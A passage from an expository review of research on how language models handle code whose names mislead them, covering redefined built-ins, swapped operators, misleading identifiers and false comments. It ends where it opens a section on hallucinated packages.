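Test failures give a better idea of how often hidden built-ins break a program. *Fixing Function-Level Code Generation Errors for Foundation Large Language Models* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models on the 164 short Python problems in HumanEval. Most were open models related to CodeLlama, and the best solved 63% of the problems. Each model attempted every problem ten times, and 12,837 of the 22,960 attempts failed.

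The researchers sorted the failures by the exception Python raised. The last column shows how a hidden built-in could cause each type of failure.

| Exception | Failures | Share | Possible role of a hidden built-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssertionError (usually a wrong answer) | 8,171 | 63.64% | A replacement function runs but gives a wrong result |
| NameError | 2,916 | 22.71% | None, because hiding a name does not remove it |
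| SyntaxError | 739 | 5.76% | None |
| ValueError | 337 | 2.63% | Unlikely |
| IndexError | 291 | 2.27% | Unlikely |
| TypeError | 220 | 1.71% | The program calls a list or number as a function |
| UnboundLocalError | 2 | 0.02% | `max = max(values)` inside a function |
| Seven other types | 161 | 1.25% | Unlikely |

The line `max = max(values)` inside a function always raises an UnboundLocalError when Python reaches it. Only two of the 22,960 attempts ended in an UnboundLocalError, and the paper's example has a different cause, a variable called `prefix` that gets its value inside a loop that may never run. So reusing a built-in's name in this way stopped at most one attempt.

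A call to an overwritten `list` or `max` usually raises a TypeError. Even if overwritten built-ins had caused all 220 TypeErrors, they would have stopped fewer than 1% of the attempts. The true share must be lower, because one of the TypeErrors comes from the call `sum(array[0], array[-1])`, where the built-in is intact but the model gave it two numbers instead of a list.

HumanEval's functions are only a few lines long, which leaves little room to overwrite a built-in function and call it later. The tests also stop at the first exception, so an earlier error can hide a later one. A replacement function that returns a wrong number instead of raising an exception would be counted among the thousands of wrong answers.

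Another failed program from Wen and colleagues hides a built-in function, but that isn't why it fails. It begins with `def check_dict_case(dict):`, so the parameter hides the built-in `dict`. HumanEval supplies that line, and the model wrote only the body of the function. The program fails because it calls a string method on every key in a dictionary, and some keys may not be strings. Hiding `dict` is harmless here because the function never uses the built-in. But if the model had added `isinstance(dict, dict)` to check that the argument was a dictionary, Python would have used the argument in place of the type and raised a TypeError.

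### Names that do not match

NameErrors were far more common than either exception linked to hidden built-ins. They occur when a program uses a name that has no definition within reach. Wen and colleagues give three causes but do not count them separately:

- The program uses a module without importing it, as when a model calls `functools.reduce` without `import functools`.
- The model defines a function under one name and calls it by another.
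- The model produces no code, so the test can't find the function it should run.

The results of a repair program suggest that missing imports were the main cause. Wen and colleagues wrote LlmFix, which uses fixed rules to correct indentation, cut off unfinished extra functions and add missing imports. It repaired 17.1% of the failures, or about 2,200. Syntax and indentation errors together accounted for only 771 failures, so most of the other repairs were probably missing imports. That would make missing imports about half of all NameErrors. (LlmFix also removes stray test statements, which may explain some of the repairs.)

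The paper calls the mismatch between a function's definition and its call a "misremembered" name. In its example, the model had to decide whether the length of the overlap between two intervals is a prime number. This is a shortened version:

```python
def intersection(a, b):
    start, end = max(a[0], b[0]), min(a[1], b[1])
    if end < start:
        return "NO"
    return "YES" if isPrime(end - start) else "NO"
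```

def is_prime(num):
    ...
```

The model wrote the call first, in the style of Java, and then defined the function in the usual Python style. A model that writes `np` after importing NumPy as `num` makes a similar error, because a common form displaces the one already in the file. The two spellings may also consist of different tokens, which could make the mismatch harder to avoid, but the study did not test this. If the intervals don't overlap, the function returns "NO" before it reaches the faulty call, so a test with only such intervals would miss the error.

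Wen and colleagues consider simple rules unsuitable for repairing these errors automatically, because a program can't always determine which function the code should call. The errors are easier to detect, since Pylint reports undefined names as error E0602 without running the code. In the ChatGPT study, Arefin and colleagues found that undefined names made up more than 80% of just over 300 errors. Some of those may be harmless on LeetCode, which supplies certain common definitions itself.

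An older study, *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2024), found that models also call functions that don't exist anywhere in the program. It examined 333 faulty programs by the early code models Codex, CodeGen and PanGu-Coder. In one, Codex had to convert file paths into search patterns and called a function named `find_path_to_glob`, which it never defined. The researchers call this a hallucinated object, and it accounted for 9.57% of the labels they assigned.

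None of the ten bug types in that study is specific to overwritten built-ins, nor is any of the 17 types of mistake that Chen, Yu and colleagues found in code by GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder. Both studies included programs that crashed, so crashes caused by overwritten built-ins would have been eligible. Either these errors were rare, or the researchers put them in a broader category, such as misuse of functions.

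No published count seems to compare redefined built-ins in code by the leading models of 2025 and 2026 with those in human code. Researchers could easily produce one by giving people and models the same tasks and running Pylint on the results with only W0622 switched on. The tasks should include long programs and notebooks as well as short functions, since a clash becomes more likely when more code follows the redefinition. Researchers would then need to run the programs and record how many redefinitions cause a failure, because the warning alone can't show that.

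## Code in which built-in functions have been redefined

A model that overwrites a built-in function by accident has lost track of a name's usual meaning. A program can also change the meaning of a name on purpose, in plain view, and the model then has to give up the usual meaning and follow the new one. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, tested this with programs that begin as follows:

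```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

Python looks up both names on the right of the first line before it assigns anything, so `len` then refers to the function that displays text and `print` to the one that measures length. The docstring (the text under the `def` line) describes what the function should do, and the model has to write the rest of the function.

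The correct continuation is `len(print(x))`. If `x` is "cat", the inner call returns 3 and the outer call displays it. The usual line, `print(len(x))`, displays "cat" and then stops with a TypeError, because the inner call returns Python's empty value, `None`, which has no length.

Swapping names consistently throughout a program is a semantics-preserving rewrite. Computer scientists call this invariance α-equivalence, and the paper writes it as follows:

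f(T(g, x)) = f(x)

Here x is a program, g is a rule for exchanging names, T applies that rule to the program, and f gives the program's behaviour. For a single function, the equation fails if the exchanged names are defined elsewhere, as `len` and `print` are. The swap line corrects this by exchanging the definitions too. An interpreter runs the swapped function as easily as the original.

### Comparing two versions of 1,000 functions

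Miceli-Barone and colleagues took their test programs from 559 Python repositories on GitHub, each with at least 100 stars. They randomly picked 1,000 functions that had a docstring and used at least two built-in functions. For each function, they chose two of its built-ins and added a line above the function that swaps the two. They prepared two versions of the function body, the original and one with the two names exchanged to match the swap.

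In one example, the swap line is `len, open = open, len`, and the function imports a Python file. The original body contains `with open(path, 'rb')`, which is wrong after the swap, and the corrected body has `with len(path, 'rb')`. The only other difference between the two bodies is one more exchanged name.

The researchers computed the probability that each model gave to each body after the swap line, the function's first line and the docstring, so the models did not have to write anything. A model was right if it gave the corrected body the higher probability. The researchers also calculated a loss, which is larger the more a model favours the wrong body. A model that makes the wrong body 1,000 times as probable as the corrected one has a higher loss than a model that makes it 10 times as probable, although both are wrong.

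All the models scored zero. They came from OpenAI, Salesforce, Meta and Google, ranged from 80 million to 175 billion parameters, and included several trained specially on code. In some families, the larger models also had a higher loss. This is called inverse scaling, since larger models normally do better. The table shows the correlation between model size and loss, so a positive value means that larger models favoured the wrong body more strongly.

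| Model family | Sizes tested | Range (billions of parameters) | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (Meta) | 6 | 0.125–13 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 4 | 0.35–175 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | 4 | 0.35–175 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| CodeGen, several languages (Salesforce) | 4 | 0.35–16 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| CodeGen, further trained on Python | 4 | 0.35–16 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
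| Codex (OpenAI) | 2 | 12–175 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| FLAN-T5 (Google) | 5 | 0.08–11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

Inverse scaling is clear only in the three model families trained mainly on ordinary text. The apparent opposite trend in Codex means little because its correlation is based on two points, which always give 1 or −1 unless the two results are equal.

The CodeGen models with extra training on Python did worse than the models they were built from. This is likely because real Python code almost never swaps `len` and `open`, so each additional file strengthens the tendency to write `open(path, 'rb')`. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), which analyses the results of a public contest for tasks of this kind, puts the built-in swap in a group of failures called "Strong Prior", in which a model repeats a sequence from its training instead of following the instructions in the prompt.

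A further test by Miceli-Barone and colleagues supports this explanation. They swapped functions from the repositories themselves or from outside libraries, instead of built-in ones, and ran the four GPT-3 models on the resulting code. The models still favoured the wrong body, and the larger ones did so more, but the losses were smaller. Those names are less standardised, so the models have a weaker habit to overcome.

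### Chat models of 2023

OpenAI and Anthropic did not let outsiders see the probabilities their chat models assigned to a text, so the researchers turned the test into a multiple-choice question. They gave each model both complete programs and asked it to answer with only the number of the one more likely to be correct. They showed each pair twice, once in each order.

Two versions of Anthropic's Claude chose the correct program in 10 to 18% of cases, and the larger version did better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time. Guessing or always choosing the first program would give 50%, so confusion or a preference for one position can't explain these scores. The models could tell the programs apart and chose the ordinary-looking one. The prompt may have made this worse, because "more likely to be correct" can be read as a question about what programs usually look like, and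 because the models had no chance to work through the swap before answering.

Letting ChatGPT explain its reasoning made little difference in one conversation. It correctly explained that the first line makes `len` run the print function and `print` run the length function, but it still answered `print(len(x))`. It defended this answer when asked to think step by step, and repeated it after admitting several mistakes in its explanation.

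GPT-4 did better. It first wrote `print(len(x))`, changed this to `len(x)` after two questions from the user, and corrected it to `len(print(x))` after a third. The paper's summary that the models were "still unable to provide the correct continuations" is therefore too strong for GPT-4, although the user's questions had indicated where the error was.

### How much the swap test proves

Nobody swaps `len` and `open` in a real program, and many tasks with inverse scaling are similarly contrived. Miceli-Barone and colleagues acknowledge that critics could dismiss such tasks as edge cases, but reply that popular libraries do redefine default names, so a coding assistant will meet the problem in practice. This answers only part of the objection, because a library usually replaces a built-in with something that does a similar job. After `from codecs import open`, for example, `open` still opens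 files, so a model that ignores the import will often write correct code. Swapping the functions is a good test of whether a model follows a redefinition at all, but the zero scores do not show how often assistants fail in ordinary projects.

The evidence for inverse scaling is also weaker than the high correlations suggest. The researchers could test only two to six sizes in each family, and they list the resulting weak statistics among the paper's limitations. In the GPT-3 family, the loss rose with every increase in size, but four models would fall in that order by chance one time in 24. The OPT and InstructGPT results trend in the same direction, which helps, but InstructGPT is not independent evidence because OpenAI built it from GPT-3. The researchers suggest repeating the test on a family with more sizes, though even a well-established trend might reverse in models larger than those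 tested.

The zero scores do not depend on these trends, but they come from comparing two fixed texts. A model that writes its own code could avoid both, for instance by displaying the length without either function. The chat experiment does not show whether models would do this, because it asked them to choose between two programs, not write one. The researchers tested code writing only on a few examples, by hand. In one, they gave GPT-3.5 two correctly completed functions after a swap of `len` and `print`, and then a new function to complete after a swap of `any` and `all`. The model used `any` and `all` in their normal senses and made the same mistake on repeated attempts. These examples agree with the likelihood results but are too few to give an error rate.

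### Swapped and unfamiliar operators

The same conflict can arise with operators such as `+`. Python lets a programmer make `+` do anything for a new class of objects, including subtract. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on such changes. The prompt contained a full set of formal rules for `C*`, a small language that resembles C. Under one rule, for example, a `+` between two numbers gives their sum. The models then had to work out the final value of every variable in a program.

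The researchers changed the rules in two ways, which a program of two lines can illustrate (leaving out the declarations that `C*` requires):

```c
a = 7;
b = (a + 3);
```

Under the standard rules, `b` is 10. In the KeywordSwap version, pairs of operators exchange meanings, so `+` subtracts, `-` adds, and `b` is 4. Multiplication also swaps with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". Words such as `while` and `break` keep their meanings.

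In the version called KeywordObf, symbols that the model has hardly ever seen replace both the operators and the words. With ◆ for assignment and ★ for addition, the program looks like this:

```text
a ◆ 7;
b ◆ (a ★ 3);
```

The result is 10 again, but the model can find this out only from the rules. (Thimmaiah and colleagues used letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, a medieval alphabet.)

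The researchers first checked that the models could read the formal notation by asking them to match rules with English descriptions. Most models were almost always right. The main test used 162 short human-written programs, with the variable names replaced by random strings so that they gave no hints. The table shows the percentage of programs for which a model got all the final values right. They wrote the rules in two notations, the K framework and the finer-grained small-step semantics, in which each rule covers a single elementary operation.

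| Model | K, standard | K, swapped | K, unfamiliar | Small-step, standard | Small-step, swapped | Small-step, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 26 | 6 | 8 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, written steps | 78 | 2 | 38 | 65 | 3 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3 70B, written steps | 75 | 3 | 56 | 77 | 2 | 48 |
| DeepSeek-Llama 70B (reasoning) | 88 | 2 | 58 | 89 | 2 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
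| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning) | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |

Most models did much worse with swapped operators than with unfamiliar symbols. When Llama-3.3 wrote out its steps, it solved about half the programs with unfamiliar symbols, which it could only have done by using the rules in the prompt. It solved almost none of the programs with swapped operators, although the prompt gave rules of the same form. It more likely failed because it used the familiar meaning of `+` instead of the rule for `+`, since its success with unfamiliar symbols shows that an inability to apply new rules cannot be the main reason.

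Tokenisation can't explain the gap either. Swapping the meanings of operators leaves a program's length in tokens unchanged, at a median of 81 for these programs. The unfamiliar letters often split into several tokens each, which raised the median to 142, yet the models did better with them than with the swapped operators. If awkward tokens were the main problem, the models would have done worse with the letters.

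Writing out steps raised GPT-4o-mini's score under the standard rules from 26% to 78% with the K notation, but lowered its score with swapped operators from 6% to 2%. Steps help a model keep track of values, but if it reads `+` as addition at every step, it still does the wrong calculation. Special training in reasoning was not always enough either, as DeepSeek-Llama scored 2%.

Some models did much better with one notation for the rules than with another. QwQ solved 71% of the swapped programs with the K rules but 7% with the small-step rules, although both sets define the same language. A model's ability to override a familiar meaning may therefore depend on how the prompt presents the new one.

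### Longer programs

The swap barely affected Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs but lowered its score on long ones. Thimmaiah and colleagues also tested programs generated by a fuzzer, a tool that produces random test programs. These had a median of 794 lines and deeply nested loops and conditions. With the K rules, Gemini scored 69% under the standard meanings, 49% with unfamiliar symbols and 26% with swapped ones. GPT-5-mini scored 51%, 23% and 14%.

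Long programs are hard under any rules, but swapping operators adds another chance of error each time a swapped operator appears. If a model read each swapped operator correctly 99% of the time (an invented figure) and its mistakes were independent, it would get through 10 such operations without a mistake about 90% of the time, but through 100 only about 37% of the time. A model that occasionally reverts to the old meaning can therefore still score well on short programs.

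The researchers also asked models to list the rules that apply at each step in programs where no stored value changes until the end, which removes most of the work of tracking values. With the K rules, the swap still lowered o3-mini's score from 93% to 65%, so part of its difficulty was choosing the right rule. Gemini's score fell only from 99% to 98%.

### Predicting whether a program stops with an error

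Working out every final value takes many steps, and a model can fail at any of them. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, therefore asked for less. A model had to predict whether a `C*` program is valid and, if not, name the rule it breaks. The researchers took 491 valid programs and made five faulty versions of each, which contained one of these errors:

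- a `break` outside a loop
- a `continue` outside a loop
- a division by zero
- a remainder calculation with zero as the divisor
- the use of an undeclared variable

They used the same two changes to the rules, but chose unfamiliar symbols that are each a single token. All the models were open-weight. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the human-written programs for the three best models, and for one of those models when it answered without writing out steps.

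| Model | K, standard | K, swapped | K, unfamiliar | Small-step, standard | Small-step, swapped | Small-step, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B (reasoning) | 99 | 77 | 98 | 98 | 71 | 88 |
| Ministral 3 14B, written steps | 99 | 79 | 91 | 99 | 78 | 89 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, written steps | 99 | 81 | 72 | 97 | 78 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, direct answer | 70 | 57 | 39 | 92 | 71 | 45 |

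Over all the models, the median loss was 19 percentage points with swapped operators and 32 with unfamiliar symbols. This seems to contradict the earlier paper, where swapping did more damage. But the two changes are not equally demanding in this task. Take the following program:

```c
a = 12;
b = (a * 0);
```

The program is valid under the standard rules. Under KeywordSwap, `*` means division, so the second line divides by zero, and a model that reads `*` as multiplication will miss the error. The other four kinds of error look the same under both sets of rules, because the swap does not change `break`, `continue`, the remainder sign or variable names. Valid programs and the five kinds of faulty program each make up a sixth of the test, so a model that ignored the swap could get about five sixths (83%) of the answers right.

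No model scored above 81% on these programs with swapped operators. The best models scored close to what they would get by recognising every error except division by zero. Marinov and colleagues report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, and that on programs written by people, DeepSeek-Qwen and Qwen2.5-Coder most often erred by calling a faulty program valid. So a loss of about 20 points may mean that a model hardly followed the operators' new meanings.

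The unfamiliar symbols replace `break`, `continue` and the signs for division and remainder, so a model has to look up the rules for four of the five errors. The larger median loss reflects this extra work. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B and Ministral 3 14B, which could do it, did better with unfamiliar symbols than with swapped ones, as in the earlier paper.

On the long fuzzer-generated programs, DeepSeek-Qwen's score with the K rules fell from 89% to 58% under the swap. Missing the divisions by zero would explain a fall to only about 74%, so the swap must have caused other mistakes too, perhaps by making the programs harder to follow.

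### Whether the 2023 result still holds

Neither of the 2026 papers repeats the swap of built-in functions, so neither directly updates the zero scores. Both test whether models can work out what a program does, whereas the 2023 experiment tested whether they could continue one. A complete set of rules with an instruction to apply them is a stronger cue than one unusual line above an ordinary function, so a model that follows swapped operators might still write the usual `print(len(x))` when the built-in functions are swapped.

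The 2023 result probably no longer holds for language models in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 to 98% on short programs, which shows that a model can set aside a very common meaning when the prompt replaces it, and neither paper tested the strongest models of 2026. The newer results also give little support to inverse scaling. In the exit-code study, the four sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, from 3 to 32 billion parameters, scored 25%, 49%, 74% and 81% with swapped operators and written steps. Most of that rise may come from a drop in errors unrelated to the swap, but the scores don't suggest that larger models did worse.

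The tendency behind the 2023 result persists. Several models from 2024 and 2025 almost never applied the new meaning of a swapped operator, even when they could apply equally new rules to symbols with no familiar meaning. In long programs, even Gemini lost most of its accuracy when operators were swapped.

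## Misleading names in code that models read

When a program swaps `len` and `print`, a model has to follow the names' new meanings. In other experiments, researchers keep the program's behaviour the same but change its names or comments so that they no longer match what the code does. They then ask a model what the code returns or what it is for. These changes go further than rewriting `sortedLst` as `sorted_lst`, which keeps the words in the name.

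Suppose a programmer has given a summing function the wrong name:

```python
def compute_max(values):
    result = 0
    for v in values:
        result += v
    return result
```

The call `compute_max([3, 9, 4])` returns 16, the sum of the list, but a reader who trusts the name would expect 9. Renaming the function does not change its result. If a model consistently answers 16 when the function is called `compute_sum` and 9 when it is called `compute_max`, the name must be causing the error.

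### Four kinds of renaming

The idea of a summing function called `compute_max` comes from Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*. They renamed the identifiers in each program in four ways:

- Placeholders, such as `var1` and `method1`, show only what kind of thing a name refers to.
- Look-alike names consist of characters that are hard to tell apart.
- Cross-domain names come from an unrelated field, such as `adrenaline_fd` from medicine.
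- Misleading names describe something that the code does not do.

Four models then predicted the output of 37 programs from ClassEval, a benchmark of Python classes, and 96 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems. All the programs had many branches. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over five runs.

| Model and benchmark | Original | Placeholders | Look-alike | Cross-domain | Misleading |
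|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ClassEval | 76.6 | 70.2 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, ClassEval | 92.6 | 86.4 | 87.3 | 88.2 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, ClassEval | 90.0 | 85.5 | 69.3 | 89.8 | 88.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, ClassEval | 81.1 | 83.4 | 72.0 | 79.9 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4o, LiveCodeBench | 82.9 | 75.5 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B, LiveCodeBench | 99.3 | 94.5 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 93.8 |
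| DeepSeek-V3, LiveCodeBench | 99.3 | 98.6 | 91.8 | 98.6 | 97.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick, LiveCodeBench | 80.2 | 65.3 | 56.4 | 63.9 | 75.5 |

Accuracy fell in 31 of the 32 comparisons. Misleading names reduced it least, by an average of 3.6 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for placeholders, 5.6 for cross-domain names and 11.7 for look-alike names. Some of the losses are too small to be meaningful. On ClassEval, a single program accounts for 2.7 points, which is more than DeepSeek-V3 or Llama lost there with misleading names.

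Look-alike names probably cause errors for a different reason than misleading names do. A tokeniser is likely to split them into several tokens, and the model then has to distinguish variables that differ in only a few characters, which is closer to a spelling task. Misleading names consist of ordinary words that are easy to tell apart, so the way they are tokenised is unlikely to explain the errors they cause.

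The reason plain placeholders lower accuracy is less obvious. Le and colleagues suspected that familiar names help models recall benchmark programs and their outputs from training. They tested this by giving the programs new inputs and counting how often a model answered with the output for the old input. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did so 13 times with the original names, 5 times with look-alike names and twice with misleading ones. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. Recall may therefore have inflated some of the original scores, and renaming removes part of that advantage. But DeepSeek-V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench and still lost 7.5 points with look-alike names, so this kind of memorisation doesn't explain every loss.

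### Missing names and false comments

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on 1,279 questions from LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval, a set of short functions written by a model. One of its changes to the code replaced all names with placeholders. When the models answered LiveCodeBench questions directly, without writing out steps, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 16.77 points, DeepSeek-V3 lost 16.35 and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 18.09. The placeholders did not suggest anything false, so these losses come from missing names rather than misleading ones.

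CodeCrash added misleading text to programs, in the form of false comments, `print` statements with false messages, or a comment with a plausible but wrong hint about the program's behaviour. The table shows the average loss in percentage points for direct answers.

| Change to the program | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Placeholders instead of names | 2.38 | 8.20 |
| False comments | 11.98 | 15.96 |
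| False messages in `print` statements | 12.28 | 14.95 |
| Wrong hint | 7.09 | 17.83 |

Placeholders did little harm on CRUXEval because its functions are all already called `f`. Models also differed in which kind of text misled them most. On LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7.10 points to false comments and 32.08 to wrong hints, while DeepSeek-V3 lost 28.04 to the comments and 20.11 to the hints.

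Lam and colleagues conclude that larger and newer models lose less accuracy when programs are altered. Their score combines results for the added text and for a version of each program with placeholders, rewritten conditions and useless extra code. By that score, Llama 3.1 lost 23% of its accuracy at 8 billion parameters and 16% at 405 billion, and the newer Llama 3.3 lost less than Llama 3.1 of the same size. Gemini is an exception, since 2.0 Flash lost 31% and the older 1.5 Flash lost 18%.

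This conclusion does not hold when only the names are changed. When placeholders replaced the names in LiveCodeBench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 16.77 points, more than the 9.32 lost by the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. Qwen2.5 also lost more at 32 billion parameters (10.79 points) than at 7 billion (7.24).

Writing out steps reduced the average loss on the combined score from 23% to 14%, and GPT-4o's loss from 18% to 4%. An instruction to ignore comments worked best when models also wrote out steps. With false comments in the LiveCodeBench programs, the instruction raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 39.74% to 41.75% when it answered directly, and from 70.15% to 82.05% when it wrote out steps. Without the false comments, the model scored 92.07% with steps.

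The combined changes to names and structure barely affected reasoning models, but wrong hints could still mislead them. OpenAI's o3-mini, with a high reasoning budget, answered every LiveCodeBench question correctly without hints and 71.61% with wrong ones. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by less than one point, though it wrote nearly three times as much. QwQ-32B was also mostly accurate, but in four of the 479 tasks it produced more than 32,000 tokens. In one of these, it worked out the correct output early, repeatedly reconsidered it because of the hint, and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

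### Errors that follow the name

A model may score lower after renaming because the new names mislead it, or only because the original names are gone. Shen, Xi and colleagues (September 2026) separated these effects with a framework called Face/Off. For each program, they made one version with neutral placeholders and another with names taken from an unrelated program, the donor.

They then showed a model the code with two descriptions, one of the program itself and one of the donor, and asked it to choose the one that matched the code. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

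| Model | Original names | Placeholders | Donor's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.84 | 81.35 | 52.39 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.63 | 98.63 | 73.27 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 98.98 | 98.63 | 78.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.98 | 98.98 | 76.11 |

Three of the models did about equally well with original names and placeholders, so they could recognise the program from its structure. With the donor's names, they chose the donor's description in about a quarter of cases. These errors clearly go in the direction that the names suggest. (All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.)

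The same thing can happen when a model writes code. In one example, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to finish a function that computes the mean absolute deviation, the average distance of numbers from their mean. It succeeded with the original names and with placeholders. When the function was called `even_odd_count` and the mean was stored as `even_count`, the model counted the even and odd numbers instead, although the previous line had divided a sum by a length.

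Over the whole completion test, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 86.22% of the problems with original names, 89.37% with placeholders and 57.48% with the donor's names. False names therefore did much more harm than missing ones, the opposite of the average result in *When Names Disappear*. The tasks probably explain the difference, because a model that predicts an output is given the whole program, while one that completes a function without a description has to infer what the programmer intended from a few clues, including the name.

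A further experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this explanation. They asked three models for the type of a variable, such as a number or a dictionary, in 317 cases where the surrounding code determined the type. Replacing the variable's name with a placeholder or a misleading name changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and GPT-4o-mini was slightly more accurate with misleading names than with the original ones.

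The researchers also tried to reduce the models' reliance on names, either by including examples of renamed code with correct answers in the prompt or by telling the model to replace all names with placeholders before answering. Both methods improved several of the summaries of code with misleading names, but neither made them as good as the summaries of ordinary code.

Fine-tuning CodeT5, a small model for code, on code with placeholders raised its score on summaries of misleadingly named code from 11.69 to 14.95, but lowered its score on code with original names from 22.64 to 20.85. The score measures overlap with a summary written by a person. Mixing ordinary code into the training data preserved the score on code with original names but removed most of the gain on misleadingly named code.

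### Comparison with human readers

Programmers use names as clues too, and misleading ones can give them a false first impression of a program. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in 50 computer science undergraduates. Each student predicted the output of 12 short Python or JavaScript functions with pencil and paper. Some functions had meaningless names, and others had names from an unrelated subject, such as `smoothArea` instead of `fibfib`.

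*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, June 2026) tested seven open models with at most 8 billion parameters on the same functions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models and for the students.

| Reader | Original | Meaningless names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 |
| SmolLM3 3B (reasoning) | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 |
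| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 |
| All students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| Beginners | 34.2 | 26.7 | 26.3 |
| Intermediate students | 45.1 | 43.1 | 37.5 |
| Most experienced students | 40.5 | 44.0 | 55.6 |

The two best models lost 12.0 and 10.8 points with misleading names but hardly any with meaningless ones. The students lost only 2.4 points with misleading names, but they took about a minute longer per question than with the original code, which took them 140 seconds on average. They may have noticed that the names were unhelpful and traced the code more carefully.

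But the human figures are imprecise. Each version received about 120 answers, so a loss of 2.4 points is about three answers and could easily be due to chance. The "original" version also called every function `myFunct`, so even there the students did not see a truthful function name. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen take the high score of the most experienced group as a sign that experts reason from structure, but this was a small group of undergraduates, and its score may also be due to chance. The models' scores are low partly because they average over 21 prompts, some of which left little room for reasoning.

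Neither paper shows that people's wrong answers followed the names. The function `fibfib` adds up the previous three numbers in a sequence and returns 927 for the input 14. Eleven of the twelve students who had the original or the misleading version were wrong, and most of them gave a number close to 14 or a small Fibonacci number. They seem to have guessed instead of doing a long calculation. A name like `smoothArea` doesn't suggest any particular number, so this kind of question could hardly reveal whether a reader believed the name. A function called `compute_max` that returns a sum would be a better test for both people and models.

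The paper does report that the four reasoning models tended to fail on the same tasks as the students, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.47. The other three models' failures had almost no relation to the students'. These correlations cover all the altered versions, including changes to the order of execution, so they aren't specific to names.

### A defect or a sensible habit

These results may mean that models lack a real understanding of code. The meaning of a name doesn't affect how Python runs a program, so a model that has worked out what the program does should give the same answer whatever the names are. Lam and colleagues take roughly this view and describe the models' reliance on natural language as a fundamental limitation.

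The other interpretation is that names are usually truthful and a good reader should use them. Some tasks depend on them. GPT-4o recognised a ClassEval program as the game Minesweeper when it had the original names, but after renaming, the model only described the code line by line. Across all ClassEval programs, renaming lowered GPT-4o's summary score from 87.3 to 58.7. A person would also struggle to tell what a renamed program was for, because the names held information that the rest of the code did not.

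How far a model should trust a name depends on how well it can read the code. Suppose 99% of function names are truthful, and a model misreads a long function 20% of the time (both figures are invented). When its reading conflicts with the name, there are two main possibilities:

- The name is true and the model misread the code: 0.99 × 0.20 = 0.198
- The name is false and the model read the code correctly: 0.01 × 0.80 = 0.008

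A misreading is about 25 times as likely as a misleading name, so the model should go with the name. For a five-line function that the model misreads only 0.1% of the time, the probability is about 0.001 for a misreading and 0.01 for a misleading name, so the model should trust the code.

Much of the evidence fits this account. Misleading names had little effect when a few nearby lines made a variable's type clear, and false text did less harm when models wrote out their steps. Relying on a name is reasonable when a model has to answer a question about a complicated program without writing out its steps.

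Relying on such clues is harder to defend when the model can do the task without them. o3-mini answered every LiveCodeBench question correctly until the researchers added wrong hints, and three of the models in Face/Off recognised nearly every program when placeholders replaced the names but often chose the wrong description when the names were false. In a case study of two programs, *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept the name `attraction` for a repelling force in all 12 attempts to reconstruct scrambled code, even when told to check the names. It usually described the force correctly in a comment. When asked to write the program from scratch, it used the wrong name in only one of five attempts.

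Trusting names is also least reliable when code needs careful review. People who write malicious code can deliberately choose harmless-sounding names, and names in ordinary projects become false when someone changes a function without renaming it. If a team asks a model to review the summing function above, the bug the model should find is the mismatch between the name `compute_max` and the function's body.

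## Packages and functions that do not exist

Generated code can use a package that does not exist, or call a function that a real package does not contain, because the model made up the name. Researchers call these errors package hallucinations and library hallucinations.

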